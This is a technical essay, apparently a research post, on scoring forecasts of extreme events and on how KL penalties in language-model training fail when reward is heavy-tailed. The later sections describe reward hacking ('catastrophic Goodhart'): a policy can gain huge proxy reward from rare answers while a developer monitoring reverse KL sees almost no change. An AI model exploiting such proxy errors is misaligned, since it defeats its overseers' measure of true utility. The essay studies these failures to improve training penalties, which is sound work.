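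Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, adds two arguments for the log score. The first is that, with three or more possible outcomes, only the log score depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose one forecaster gives three outcomes 50%, 50% and 0%, another gives them 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%, and the first outcome occurs. The first forecaster gave that outcome more probability but gets the worse quadratic penalty, 0.50 against 0.45, because the quadratic score also depends on how the remaining probability was spread. The second argument is that only the log score agrees with Bayes factors, the ratios by which evidence should shift our trust from one forecaster to another. McCutcheon, writing on how to measure the accuracy of degrees of belief, goes further and calls the log rule "at least the clear favorite".

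The choice between the quadratic and log scores makes little difference when nobody gives tiny probabilities. Bickel rescored five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students gave probabilities to four possible answers per question. The rank correlation between total quadratic and log scores was 0.991. In an older stock-price experiment with five categories and 72 participants, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 across sessions. For rare and harmful events, where the choice does matter, the log score's defenders seem to have the better case. Selten's example is persuasive only to someone who doesn't care whether the one-in-a-million outcome is possible, and safety evaluators usually do care.

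### Outliers and scale

The log score penalizes an outcome according to how improbable it was under the forecast, so its penalty for a distant outcome depends on the forecast's own tail. CRPS penalizes the outcome according to its distance from the forecast. *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) defines a score's sensitivity index as the power of the outcome's size at which the penalty grows when the outcome is far from the forecast. For a normal forecast, the index is 2 for the log score and 1 for CRPS, so doubling the distance of a far-off outcome multiplies the log penalty by about four and the CRPS penalty by about two. For a Laplace forecast, whose tails are exponential, both indices are 1. For a power-law forecast, the log penalty grows only like the logarithm of the distance, so CRPS is more sensitive than the log score.

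Bolin and Wallin show how one outlier can determine the choice between two models. Each model predicts two quantities, which turn out to be 0 and 0.5. For the first quantity, both models give a normal distribution centered on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for model 1 and 0.1 for model 2. For the second, model 1 predicts 5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and model 2 predicts 4.9 with a standard deviation of 0.85. Model 1's forecast of the first quantity is correct and ten times sharper than model 2's, but both models are badly wrong on the second.

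| Average penalty (lower is better) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 6.42 | 6.38 | 2 |
| CRPS | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2 |
| Scaled CRPS | 1.70 | 2.09 | 1 |

Model 2 gains more from its slightly wider forecast of the second quantity than model 1 gains on the first, so it scores better overall. Bolin and Wallin consider model 2 the wrong choice. But the choice is defensible, since model 1 missed by 5.6 of its own standard deviations, which is practically impossible under a normal forecast.

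The scaled CRPS in the last row is their own proposal. Let X and X′ be independent draws from the forecast and y the outcome. The penalty is

E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|

The first term measures the miss in units of the forecast's own spread, and the second penalizes a wide spread. This makes the score locally scale invariant, meaning that a small error in the forecast's center or spread, measured relative to the true spread, incurs the same penalty however large that spread is. The log score also has this property, but CRPS does not. If rainfall varies ten times as much at one station as at another, the same relative error incurs ten times the CRPS penalty at the more variable station, which therefore dominates the average. In 500 simulated series with changing volatility, selecting models by CRPS identified the correct one considerably less often than selecting by either of the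 other two scores.

Scale invariance isn't always desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts by county, where a scale-invariant score would give people in small counties more weight than people in large ones. But in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023) argue for scale invariance when scoring forecasts of extreme rainfall, because drains and dams are already built to local conditions and so accuracy matters equally everywhere.

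### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues show that judging forecasters only on the extremes that happened can make a bad forecaster look better than a perfect one. They call this the forecaster's dilemma. People who care about extremes are tempted to judge forecasters this way. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

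In the simulation, each day has a signal drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and the outcome is the signal plus normal noise with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the signal and announces the correct distribution. The unconditional forecaster announces the long-run distribution every day. The extremist also knows the signal but shifts every forecast up by 2.5.

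| Forecaster | CRPS, all days | Log score, all days | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | Log score, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 5.90 | 0.79 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on days with extreme outcomes. This happens because scoring only the extreme days multiplies the score by a weight w(y) that is 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 otherwise, which makes a proper score improper. If g is the true density, the forecast with the best expected weighted score has a density proportional to w(y)g(y), which here gives ordinary outcomes no probability. In the flood example, a forecaster judged only in flood seasons scores best by predicting a flood every year.

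The same reversal appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model with changing volatility beat a simple one on current-quarter growth, with a CRPS of 0.292 against 0.330. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, the simple model did better, with a CRPS of 0.654 against 0.659 and a log score of 1.63 against 2.02. On the quarters with high inflation, all four models seemed to predict current-quarter inflation worse than inflation a year ahead.

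The effect fades when outcomes are highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster then predicts the extremes. Evaluators can also avoid it by selecting cases based on the forecast. For example, they can validly check how often floods followed forecasts above 30%, since a calibrated forecaster passes that test.

### Scores that weight the tail

Several statisticians have looked for scores that emphasize extremes and remain proper. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts the weight inside the integral:

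∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

With w(z) = 1 for z ≥ r and 0 below, the threshold-weighted CRPS adds up the Brier scores for thresholds from r upward. Each of those Brier scores is proper, so their sum is also proper. The evaluator applies it every day, including days when nothing extreme happened.

The censored likelihood score adapts the log score. If the outcome exceeds r, the penalty is minus the log of the forecast density at the outcome. Otherwise, the penalty is minus the log of the forecast probability of staying below r, regardless of the outcome's exact value. A related score, the conditional likelihood, uses only outcomes above r and divides the forecast density by the forecast probability of exceeding r. It is proper, but it doesn't penalize a forecast that gets the tail's shape right and makes the whole tail ten times too improbable.

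In the simulation above, these scores restore the correct ranking of the forecasters. With r at the 95th percentile, the censored score is 0.164 for the perfect forecaster, 0.204 for the unconditional one and 2.205 for the extremist.

Weighted scores are less useful for telling close competitors apart. Lerch and colleagues used the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error. When they compared the true normal distribution with a heavier-tailed t-distribution, the plain log score did about as well as the weighted scores or better. This is because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses the ratio of their likelihoods, and the log of that ratio is the difference between their total log scores. Scores that ignore the outcomes below r discard evidence that this test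 uses.

A further experiment, designed to favor the weighted scores, used 100 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution. One forecast was an equal mixture of the true distribution and a normal, and the other was the normal alone. The mixture is the better forecast under every proper score. But as the threshold rose, tests with the weighted scores stopped favoring the mixture, and tests with the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored score increasingly favored the normal. If an evaluator sets the threshold r above every observation, both scores depend only on the probability each forecast gave to exceeding r, and the forecast that gave less scores better.

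Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) found in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* that rankings can also switch as the threshold moves. In one simulation, a forecaster who ignored all current information ranked above one who overstated every average by half, but only at thresholds above about the 96th percentile. A forecaster who chooses the threshold can exploit this. The scores at such thresholds were also too close for any ranking to be reliable.

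Their formula for CRPS shows that two forecasters can describe a tail very differently and still get the same expected score. Suppose the true distribution is a Pareto, a standard power-law model, with scale 1 and shape 0.1, so that the level exceeded once in 1,000 times is 10. One forecaster halves both parameters and puts that level at 4.1, while another multiplies both by 1.63 and puts it at 21. Both forecasts have an expected CRPS of 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the true distribution.

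### The impossibility result

Taillardat and colleagues prove that no choice of weight function would solve the problem behind these ties. Two distributions are tail equivalent if they have the same upper limit and the ratio of their probabilities of exceeding x converges to a positive, finite number as x approaches that limit. For any true distribution and any weight function, one can construct a forecast that is not tail equivalent to the truth but whose expected weighted CRPS is as close to the truth's as one likes. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) extends this result to every proper score, provided that the expected scores are finite and some available forecast has a heavier tail than the truth.

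In the proof, S(A; B) is the expected penalty of forecast A when outcomes follow B. Let G be the true distribution, F any other distribution, and M the mixture (1 − λ)G + λF, where λ is the share of F.

Imagine for a moment that outcomes follow M. Since the score is proper, M does at least as well as G:

S(M; M) ≤ S(G; M)

An outcome from M comes from G with probability 1 − λ and from F with probability λ, so both sides split into two parts:

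(1 − λ) S(M; G) + λ S(M; F) ≤ (1 − λ) S(G; G) + λ S(G; F)

When outcomes follow F, no forecast beats F, so S(M; F) is at least S(F; F). Substituting this and rearranging gives

S(M; G) − S(G; G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) · [S(G; F) − S(F; F)]

The left side is the regret of announcing M when G is true. The bracket on the right doesn't depend on λ, so the regret shrinks to zero with λ. Meanwhile, the ratio of M's probability of exceeding x to G's is

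(1 − λ) + λ · P_F(Y > x)/P_G(Y > x)

If F has the heavier tail, this ratio goes to infinity as x grows, however small λ is.

For the log score, the bracket is KL(F || G), which can be infinite, but a direct argument still bounds the penalty. The density of M is everywhere at least (1 − λ) times the density of G, so M's log penalty is never more than −ln(1 − λ) above the truth's, or 0.01 nats for a 1% admixture.

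Suppose the truth is a standard normal distribution, and the forecast is the same distribution with 1% of a heavy-tailed t-distribution with two degrees of freedom mixed in. The probability of an outcome above 10 is below 10⁻²³ under the truth but one in 20,000 under the forecast. Compared with forecasting the truth, the mixture raises the expected CRPS by about two millionths, from a base of 0.56, and the expected log score by at most 0.01.

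Mixing can make the tail heavier, but it cannot lower it below 1 − λ times its original level. Understating the tail is usually the worse error for safety, and scores barely penalize that either. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is truly x⁻³ for x above 1. A forecast matches this distribution up to x = 10, which one loss in 1,000 exceeds. Beyond 10, it has the correct total probability and mean but an exponential tail. The KL divergence between the true and forecast distributions of losses beyond 10 is 0.072 nats, but only one outcome in 1,000 falls there, so the log regret is 0.00007 nats. Yet the forecast understates the chance of a loss above 100, which is truly one in a million, by a factor of about 65,000. The log score does rule out cutting the tail off entirely, since the log regret would then be infinite, but a forecast can assign extreme losses almost no probability and receive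 almost no penalty.

Asking for the tail property directly doesn't help. Many such properties are max-functionals, Brehmer and Strokorb's term for properties whose value for a mixture is the larger of the values for its parts. Examples are the worst possible loss and, for heavy-tailed distributions, the extreme value index, which describes how slowly the tail shrinks. Suppose a score made the true worst loss the uniquely best answer, and that one distribution has a worst loss of 10 and another has a worst loss of 100. The answer 10 would have the better expected score under the first distribution, and the answer 100 would under the second. As we mix the second into the first, the difference between the two expected scores changes linearly from one sign to the other, so it is zero at some mixture. But the worst loss of that mixture is 100, so the answer 100 should score strictly better there,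 which means no such score can exist.

Some other quantities that can't be elicited alone can be elicited jointly with additional quantities. The variance follows from the mean and the mean square, and expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a high quantile, can be scored together with that quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, no finite set of additional quantities makes a max-functional elicitable. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, add that using several proper scores at once doesn't get around this result.

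With enough data, a strictly proper score will rank the truth above any particular rival, including one with the wrong tail. Allen and colleagues' statement that no proper score can distinguish the truth from a forecast with the wrong tail is therefore false for strictly proper scores if taken literally. Their theorem shows that a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the truth's, so no nonzero gap in expected score is small enough to guarantee the right tail.

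Ólafsdóttir and colleagues object that the same argument would also rule out scores for ordinary purposes. Mixing a tiny share of a distribution with very distant outcomes into a forecast can raise its variance to any level while barely changing its score, yet nobody concludes that scores are useless for judging forecasts of variance. If the share is λ and there are n observations, then when nλ is small the data contain almost no trace of the added distribution, so no method could detect it. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't make the tail any safer. People who forecast catastrophes are often asking whether very distant outcomes exist, whereas people who forecast a variance usually have good reason to exclude them.

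### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail separately. They write the chance of exceeding a high threshold t by more than x as the product of two parts, the chance of exceeding t at all (occurrence) and the chance that the excess is more than x given that t was exceeded (severity).

To check occurrence, the evaluator counts the outcomes above t and divides by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts were too low. To check severity, the evaluator takes each outcome y above t and computes

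z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

For an outcome y above a threshold t, let z be the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and y. If the forecasts describe the size of the extremes correctly, the values of z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the extremes were larger than forecast. A forecast is probabilistically tail calibrated if, as t approaches the upper limit of the outcomes, the occurrence ratio tends to 1 and the distribution of z tends to uniform.

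Neither check is enough alone. A forecaster who makes the whole tail ten times too improbable passes the severity check. Allen and colleagues also describe a "misinformed" forecaster whose announced scale varies from day to day as it should but is unrelated to that day's conditions. This forecaster gets the frequency of extremes right on average. But extremes happen mostly on days when the true scale is large, and the forecaster doesn't know which days those are, so the extremes that occur are much larger than forecast.

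A forecast that is calibrated under the general definition is also tail calibrated, but the usual check is weaker and tests only whether outcomes fall evenly across the forecast's percentiles. A forecast can pass it without being tail calibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the bulk of the distribution without canceling in the tail.

The case study uses 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. Each raw forecast is a set of 51 simulations from the European weather center, ECMWF, and gives zero probability to rainfall above the highest of the 51. Allen and colleagues made two statistically corrected versions, one using a logistic distribution, which has exponential tails, and the other using a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, whose tails can follow a power law. They fitted both by minimizing CRPS on 20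 years of past forecasts.

By average CRPS the logistic version was about 1% better. The tail checks, at thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm (roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles), reversed the order. The logistic tails were much too light, and at 10 and 15 mm the tests rejected both occurrence and severity with p-values of essentially zero. The GEV version did far better:

| Threshold | p-value, occurrence | p-value, severity |
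|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| 10 mm | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| 15 mm | 0.04 | 0.83 |

Allen and colleagues call the GEV forecasts tail calibrated, but at the usual 5% level the forecasts fail one of the two tests at every threshold. The tests also treat the forecasts as independent, although one storm can bring rain to many stations on the same day, so the p-values are probably too small. The difference between the two versions is still large enough to matter to anyone who uses the forecasts for flood warnings, and ranking by CRPS would have led them to choose the worse one.

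Tail calibration has the same underlying difficulty, because it is defined in terms of a limit that no data set reaches. The check works well in the normal example with a 1% admixture. At a threshold of 3, a sample as large as the rainfall data would contain about 110 exceedances where the forecast implied 148. The check would help little in the example with the exponential tail beyond 10. The forecast is too low by a factor of six at a threshold of 40, but the same number of observations would contain only about one loss that large. The evaluator has to choose a threshold high enough to represent the tail and low enough to leave some data, and Allen and colleagues offer no formal test that accounts for this choice.

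It also gives only a pass or fail, not a ranking. As with ordinary calibration, a forecaster who announces the long-run distribution every day passes. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping the cases by relevant information, such as the season, and checking each group separately. The long-run forecaster then fails, and one can prefer the forecaster who stays calibrated in finer groups. Grouping still gives no way to compare two forecasters who both fail.

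Taillardat and colleagues instead propose comparing the whole distribution of a forecaster's CRPS values on extreme days with the distribution expected from an uninformed forecaster. In their simulation the exaggerating forecaster got the best result, so the evaluator must first exclude uncalibrated forecasters. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues find the idea useful but unclear as a general rule for ranking models.

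### Fixed thresholds and fitted families

The theorems concern behavior in the limit, so proper scores still work for any threshold fixed in advance. The chance of exceeding 100 mm of rain, for example, is an ordinary probability, and a small regret for that event limits the forecast's error. If the true chance is 0.1% and the log regret for the event is at most 0.0001, the forecast must lie between about 0.06% and 0.15%. The Brier score gives a weaker guarantee, since a forecast of zero would have a regret of only 0.000001. High quantiles also have proper scores. Brehmer and Strokorb note that in practice people often want such a quantile, or the expected shortfall beyond it, and use the extreme value index only as a step toward estimating it.

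An engineer who needs the chance that water tops a particular levee can therefore score forecasts of that event, if there are enough data. Those scores are not enough to support a claim about every level above the levee, however high.

Forecasters usually assume a shape for the tail. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues describe the common practice of fitting a GEV distribution to yearly maxima and using it for prediction, which they see as no different in principle from fitting a normal distribution to ordinary data. Within such a family, a few parameters control both the body and the tail, so a forecaster can't change the tail without also changing the part that the data cover. Brehmer and Strokorb's proof doesn't apply, because a mixture of two GEV distributions is generally not a GEV distribution. Scores can then compare forecasts of the tail, but the comparison is reliable only if the family describes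 the real tail well. If the largest floods come from a dam failure upstream and all the recorded ones came from rain, a GEV distribution fitted to the record can have an excellent score and still be useless for predicting the floods that matter most.

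## Theory: when a KL penalty fails against heavy-tailed reward

A forecast can get the tail of outcomes badly wrong and still score almost as well as the true distribution. A KL penalty in training has a similar weakness in the tail of rewards. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the normalizing constant Z of the exponentially tilted optimum is infinite, so the usual objective with a reverse KL penalty has no best policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then have arbitrarily high average reward with a reverse KL arbitrarily close to zero.

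### A worked example

Suppose every reward under the reference policy is at least 1, and the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². The average reward is then 2. About one answer in 100 million gets a reward above 10,000, and those rewards average 20,000. Now suppose a new policy gives such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the reference. These answers add 0.001 × 20,000, or 20, to the average reward, raising it to about 22.

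The density ratio of policy to reference is 100,000 for these answers and 0.999 for all others, so the reverse KL is

0.001 × ln(100,000) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) = 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105

Raising a common answer from 50% to 57% costs about as much. The other divergences disagree widely about the size of the change:

| Divergence | Value |
|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0005 |
| Forward KL | 0.0010 |
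| Total variation | 0.0010 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0105 |
| Rényi of infinite order, policy from reference | 11.5 |
| Chi-squared, policy from reference | 100 |
| Wasserstein, measured on the reward axis | 20 |

A developer who monitors only the reverse KL would conclude that almost nothing had happened. Chi-squared is large because a ratio of 100,000 with a weight of 0.001 contributes 100 to it.

The Wasserstein distance between the old and new reward distributions equals the rise in average reward, because the new policy only moves probability toward higher rewards. The distance captures the change, but penalizing it would subtract a share of every improvement, real or spurious. A Wasserstein distance between texts would be more selective, but it limits the reward only if similar texts always get similar rewards.

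At the same reverse KL of 0.0105, the policy can instead put a probability of 0.00038 on rewards above 100 million, which adds about 75,000 to the average reward.

Kwa and colleagues' proof generalizes this construction. Let q be the reference's chance of a reward above t, and let the policy raise it to c/t. The average reward then rises by about c or more, since each of these answers has a reward of at least t. The reverse KL is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/q). If the tail is exponential, ln(1/q) equals t, so the KL stays near c however large t is. If the tail is heavy, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks to zero as t grows. Since c can be any number, the policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL stays near zero.

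The result for reward distributions also holds for distributions over whole answers. The policy multiplies each complete answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, so the KL between the answer distributions equals the KL between the reward distributions. Conditioning on the tokens so far gives the policy's probability for each next token. The 0.0105 in the example is therefore the total KL for an entire answer of any length, and the average per token is even smaller.

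### What happens to true utility

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true utility V plus an error X. They prove that if a quantity is light-tailed under the reference, a limit on KL also limits its average, and the average returns to the reference's value as KL goes to zero. A standard inequality shows why. For any λ > 0,

E_π[V] ≤ (KL(π || π_ref) + ln E_ref[e^(λV)]) / λ

When V is light-tailed, the logarithm is finite for some λ, so the right side is finite. If V has a standard normal distribution under the reference, the best choice of λ limits the rise to at most √(2 KL), so a KL of 0.0105 allows a rise of at most 0.145.

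If the true utility in the worked example is standard normal, at least 19.85 of the 20 points of extra reward must therefore be error, however error and utility are related. When utility is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, the proxy reward can go to infinity while utility ends up no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

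"Catastrophic" here means that training achieved nothing, which may be harmless if the reference was safe. But the limit on utility works in both directions only if both tails of utility are light. If harm is also heavy-tailed, because rare answers can do enormous damage, the same construction applied to harm gives policies with a tiny KL and an arbitrarily bad average utility, so a small KL does not guarantee safety.

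The outcome is much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. The tilted policy's factor e^((V + X)/β) is the product of e^(V/β) and e^(X/β), so the error doesn't affect how the policy reweights utility. If utility is normal with variance 1 and error is normal with variance 4, the tilted policy raises average utility by 1/β and average error by 4/β relative to the reference. Utility makes up only a fifth of the extra reward, but it still grows without limit as β falls toward zero.

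Kwa and colleagues state this result for any light-tailed error and utility, provided that utility has no upper limit. That is slightly too broad, because the result requires a best policy to exist at every β, and with exponential tails it doesn't. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is e^(−t) and the chance that utility exceeds t is e^(−2t). As β falls toward 1, the average utility rises only from 0.5 to 1, and at β = 1 or below there is no best policy. The result holds for tails lighter than every exponential, such as those of a normal distribution.

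### Penalties that weigh large ratios more heavily

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order α above 1. A cap on this divergence limits the average of w^α under the reference, where w is the density ratio. A small increase in w raises the average reward in proportion to r and the capped average in proportion to w^(α − 1). At the best policy, r − λw^(α − 1) must therefore equal the same threshold t wherever w is positive, for some constant λ. Solving for w gives the earlier formula, in which w is proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α − 1)).

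Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, had already derived the same formula to study how large an average loss could be if the true distribution lies within a given divergence of a fitted one. Finding an insurer's worst case is mathematically the same as finding a policy's highest expected reward, with loss in place of reward. In both problems the ratio is a power of r for orders above 1 and an exponential at order 1 (KL).

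Replacing the exponential with a power is enough for some heavy tails and not for others. Hölder's inequality shows which. For rewards that are never negative,

E_π[r] = E_ref[w r] ≤ (E_ref[w^α])^(1/α) × (E_ref[r^(α/(α − 1))])^((α − 1)/α)

The cap on the divergence limits the first factor. The second is finite only if the reference's rewards have a finite average when raised to the power α/(α − 1). For a power-law tail with index k, meaning that the chance of exceeding t falls like t^(−k), this average is finite only for powers below k. The condition α/(α − 1) < k rearranges to

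α > k/(k − 1)

| Tail index k | Order must exceed | Chi-squared (order 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | limits the reward |
| 2 | 2 | just fails |
| 1.5 | 3 | fails |

If the chi-squared limit is 0.01 and rewards start at 1, then with k = 3 the average reward can rise by at most 0.087, which is the reward's standard deviation times the square root of the limit. With k = 1.5, a policy can stay within the limit and raise the average reward by 3 if it favors rewards above 10,000, by 30 if it favors rewards above 100 million, and by 300 if it favors rewards above a trillion.

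The worked example has k = 2, which is on the boundary. Favoring rewards above a single threshold gains 0.2 at a chi-squared of 0.01, wherever the threshold is. If the policy instead favors rewards in proportion to their size, its gain can exceed any limit, but it grows very slowly. The gain is about 0.49 using rewards up to a million and 0.72 using rewards up to a trillion. In practice, a penalty that fails this slowly may be good enough. At infinite order, the condition only requires the reference's average reward to be finite.

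Blanchet and Murthy reach the same condition by finding the worst-case tail. If the fitted tail has index k, the largest chance of exceeding x among distributions within a given Rényi divergence of the fitted one falls like a power law with index k(α − 1)/α. The worst-case average is finite when this index is above 1. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) extends the comparison to other divergences. Under KL, the worst-case chance falls only like 1/ln x, and under several divergences with an upper limit it doesn't fall at all. Under a Wasserstein distance with ordinary distance as the cost, it falls like 1/x, however light the fitted power-law tail is. How fast these chances fall depends on the divergence, and the size of the budget changes only their scale.

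The condition is hard to use because k is uncertain. Birghila and colleagues fitted a tail to 2,167 large Danish fire insurance claims and estimated k = 2.03. At that value any order above 1.97 is enough, so chi-squared, which has order 2, would barely qualify. But the 95% interval implied by their calculations runs from about 1.3 to 4.4, so the required order could be between 1.3 and 4.1. A developer who relies on the estimate alone could easily choose an order that offers no protection.

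Zhang and colleagues' own guarantee covers rewards in the family of tails that they grade by θ, known as sub-Weibull. For any policy π,

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ C (2^(1/θ) (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

where D_α is the Rényi divergence of π from the reference, C is the scale of the reward around its average, and c is a constant that depends on α and θ. Any order above 1 gives a finite bound, because every power of a sub-Weibull reward has a finite average. Power-law tails fall outside this family, so the theorem doesn't cover the worked example, and one needs the condition from Hölder's inequality instead.

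The bound is also loose. With θ = 1/2 and α = 2, the proof requires c to be at least 1.3, so the bound is at least 8.9C even for a policy identical to the reference. At order 1.1 it is at least 690C. The theorem proves that reward inflation has a limit, but a developer can't use it to choose a divergence budget. For small budgets, the standard-deviation bound used above is much tighter. None of these bounds proves that true utility improves, though Zhang and colleagues found a closer match between proxy and true reward in training runs with higher orders.

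### A statistical argument for chi-squared

Huang and colleagues argue for chi-squared without assuming heavy-tailed reward. In their setting, rewards lie between 0 and R, and the developer has a fixed set of n human comparisons between answers from the reference policy. The difficulty comes from the tail of density ratios. The comparisons make the reward model accurate on answers the reference often gives, but provide little evidence of its accuracy on rare ones.

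Let Δ be the reward model's error on an answer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[|Δ|] = E_ref[w |Δ|] ≤ √((1 + chi-squared) × E_ref[Δ²])

Chi-squared therefore measures how well accuracy under the reference carries over to the policy. If the reward model's mean squared error under the reference is 0.0001 and chi-squared is at most 0.1, the policy's average error is at most 0.0105. A reverse KL of 0.1 allows a much larger error, because the policy can raise the probability of an answer from one in a million to 1.2%. If the reward model overrates that answer by 10 points, this adds 0.0001 to the mean squared error under the reference, but the model overstates the policy's average reward by 0.12.

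Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, is a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that fits the policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model. The best policy under a KL penalty satisfies r = β ln w plus a constant. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in a model of how people choose between two answers, then adjusts the policy to make the observed choices as probable as possible. χPO replaces ln w with w + ln w. The new expression, called a link function, corresponds to a penalty of KL plus half the chi-squared divergence as defined here. When w is large, the w term dominates, so the density ratio grows roughly linearly with the reward.

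The penalty must keep the logarithm because pure chi-squared can reduce an answer's probability to zero, and that answer's reward then can't be recovered from the policy. Any positive weight on the logarithm prevents this, and the statistical guarantee is the same for every weight between 0 and 1.

The guarantee for χPO compares the trained policy with any other policy. With a suitable β, the trained policy's shortfall in true reward shrinks like √(C/n), where C is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the other policy from the reference. If the reference often gives good answers, C is small and the trained policy should be nearly as good as those answers. Guarantees for plain DPO depend on the largest C among the policies that training could produce. The χPO guarantee assumes that one of the available policies is optimal under the new penalty. It also includes a factor of e^(2R), which comes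 from the model of human choices and is about 485 million when R = 10.

An example with four possible answers shows the mechanism. The reference policy gives a decent answer, with reward 1/2, half the time. Two rare answers, one excellent (reward 1) and one bad (reward 0), each have probability 1/(2n). A fourth answer, with reward 0, has the remaining probability. With n comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears, so the fitted reward model may confuse the two.

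If that happens with n = 1,000 and β = 1/√n, the KL-based policy gives the bad answer more than 99.9% of the time, and the χPO policy gives it 0.8% of the time. The same β is not equally strict for both, so a fairer test uses the best β for the KL-based policy, about 0.145. Its shortfall from always giving the decent answer is then 0.03, compared with 0.004 for χPO. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which DPO fails at every β.

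Both this argument and the heavy-tail argument favor chi-squared, but neither implies the other. A chi-squared penalty fails when the reward is unbounded and has a tail index of 1.5, no matter how much data the developer has. If the reward is bounded, the catastrophic Goodhart theorems don't apply, but a KL penalty can still let the policy favor a poorly measured answer too strongly.

### Best-of-N

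Best-of-N draws N answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. It uses no penalty and depends only on how the rewards rank the answers, so it picks the same answer whether the top reward is 100 or a million.

Researchers usually report the best-of-N policy's reverse KL from the reference as ln N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, the true KL can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6 at N = 100 and keeps growing with N. The formula is nearly exact when repeated draws are unlikely, which is usually true of long answers but not of yes-or-no answers. If no answer has a probability above δ, the gap is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is 0.02 for N = 100 and δ of one in a million.

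When all rewards differ, the density ratio is N u^(N − 1), where u is the answer's rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues use this to bound the Rényi divergence of order α by

ln(N^α / (α(N − 1) + 1)) / (α − 1)

For N = 100, the Rényi divergence is 3.9 at order 2 and 4.6 at infinite order, close to the KL of 3.6. KL is a fair summary of how far best-of-N has moved because best-of-N's density ratios have no long tail. In the worked example, KL is 0.0105 but the infinite-order divergence is 11.5.

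With the power-law reward of the worked example, best-of-100 has an average reward of about 18 and gives an answer above 10,000 at most one time in a million. The policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand has a higher average reward, with less than 1/300 of the KL. Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem. A selector picks the largest of n heavy-tailed numbers with probability c/ln n and a random one otherwise. As n grows, the average of the picked number grows without limit, but a KL-based measure of how much the pick depends on the numbers stays bounded. Occasionally using best-of-N with a very large N can therefore seem harmless when judged by KL.

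Best-of-N prevents this kind of runaway reward, but heavy-tailed errors can still make it useless. Kwa and colleagues prove this for a rule that keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the kept answers returns to the reference's average as the threshold rises. This happens because the most extreme rewards come almost entirely from extreme errors. For example, suppose utility is standard normal and the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Keeping the top 1% of answers raises average utility by about 0.2, but keeping the top 0.01% raises it by only about 0.02.

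The same is true of a quantilizer as its top fraction shrinks, and of best-of-N as N grows, because best-of-N's choices amount to a mixture of such thresholds. A cap on the density ratio limits how much harm selection can do, but it can't make the selected answers better. If the errors are instead independent with tails lighter than every exponential, Kwa and colleagues show that average utility grows without limit as the threshold rises, provided utility has no upper limit.

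### How far the theorems reach

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. Real language models have a limited answer length, so they have finitely many possible answers and their reward is bounded. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The open reward models they measured looked light-tailed.

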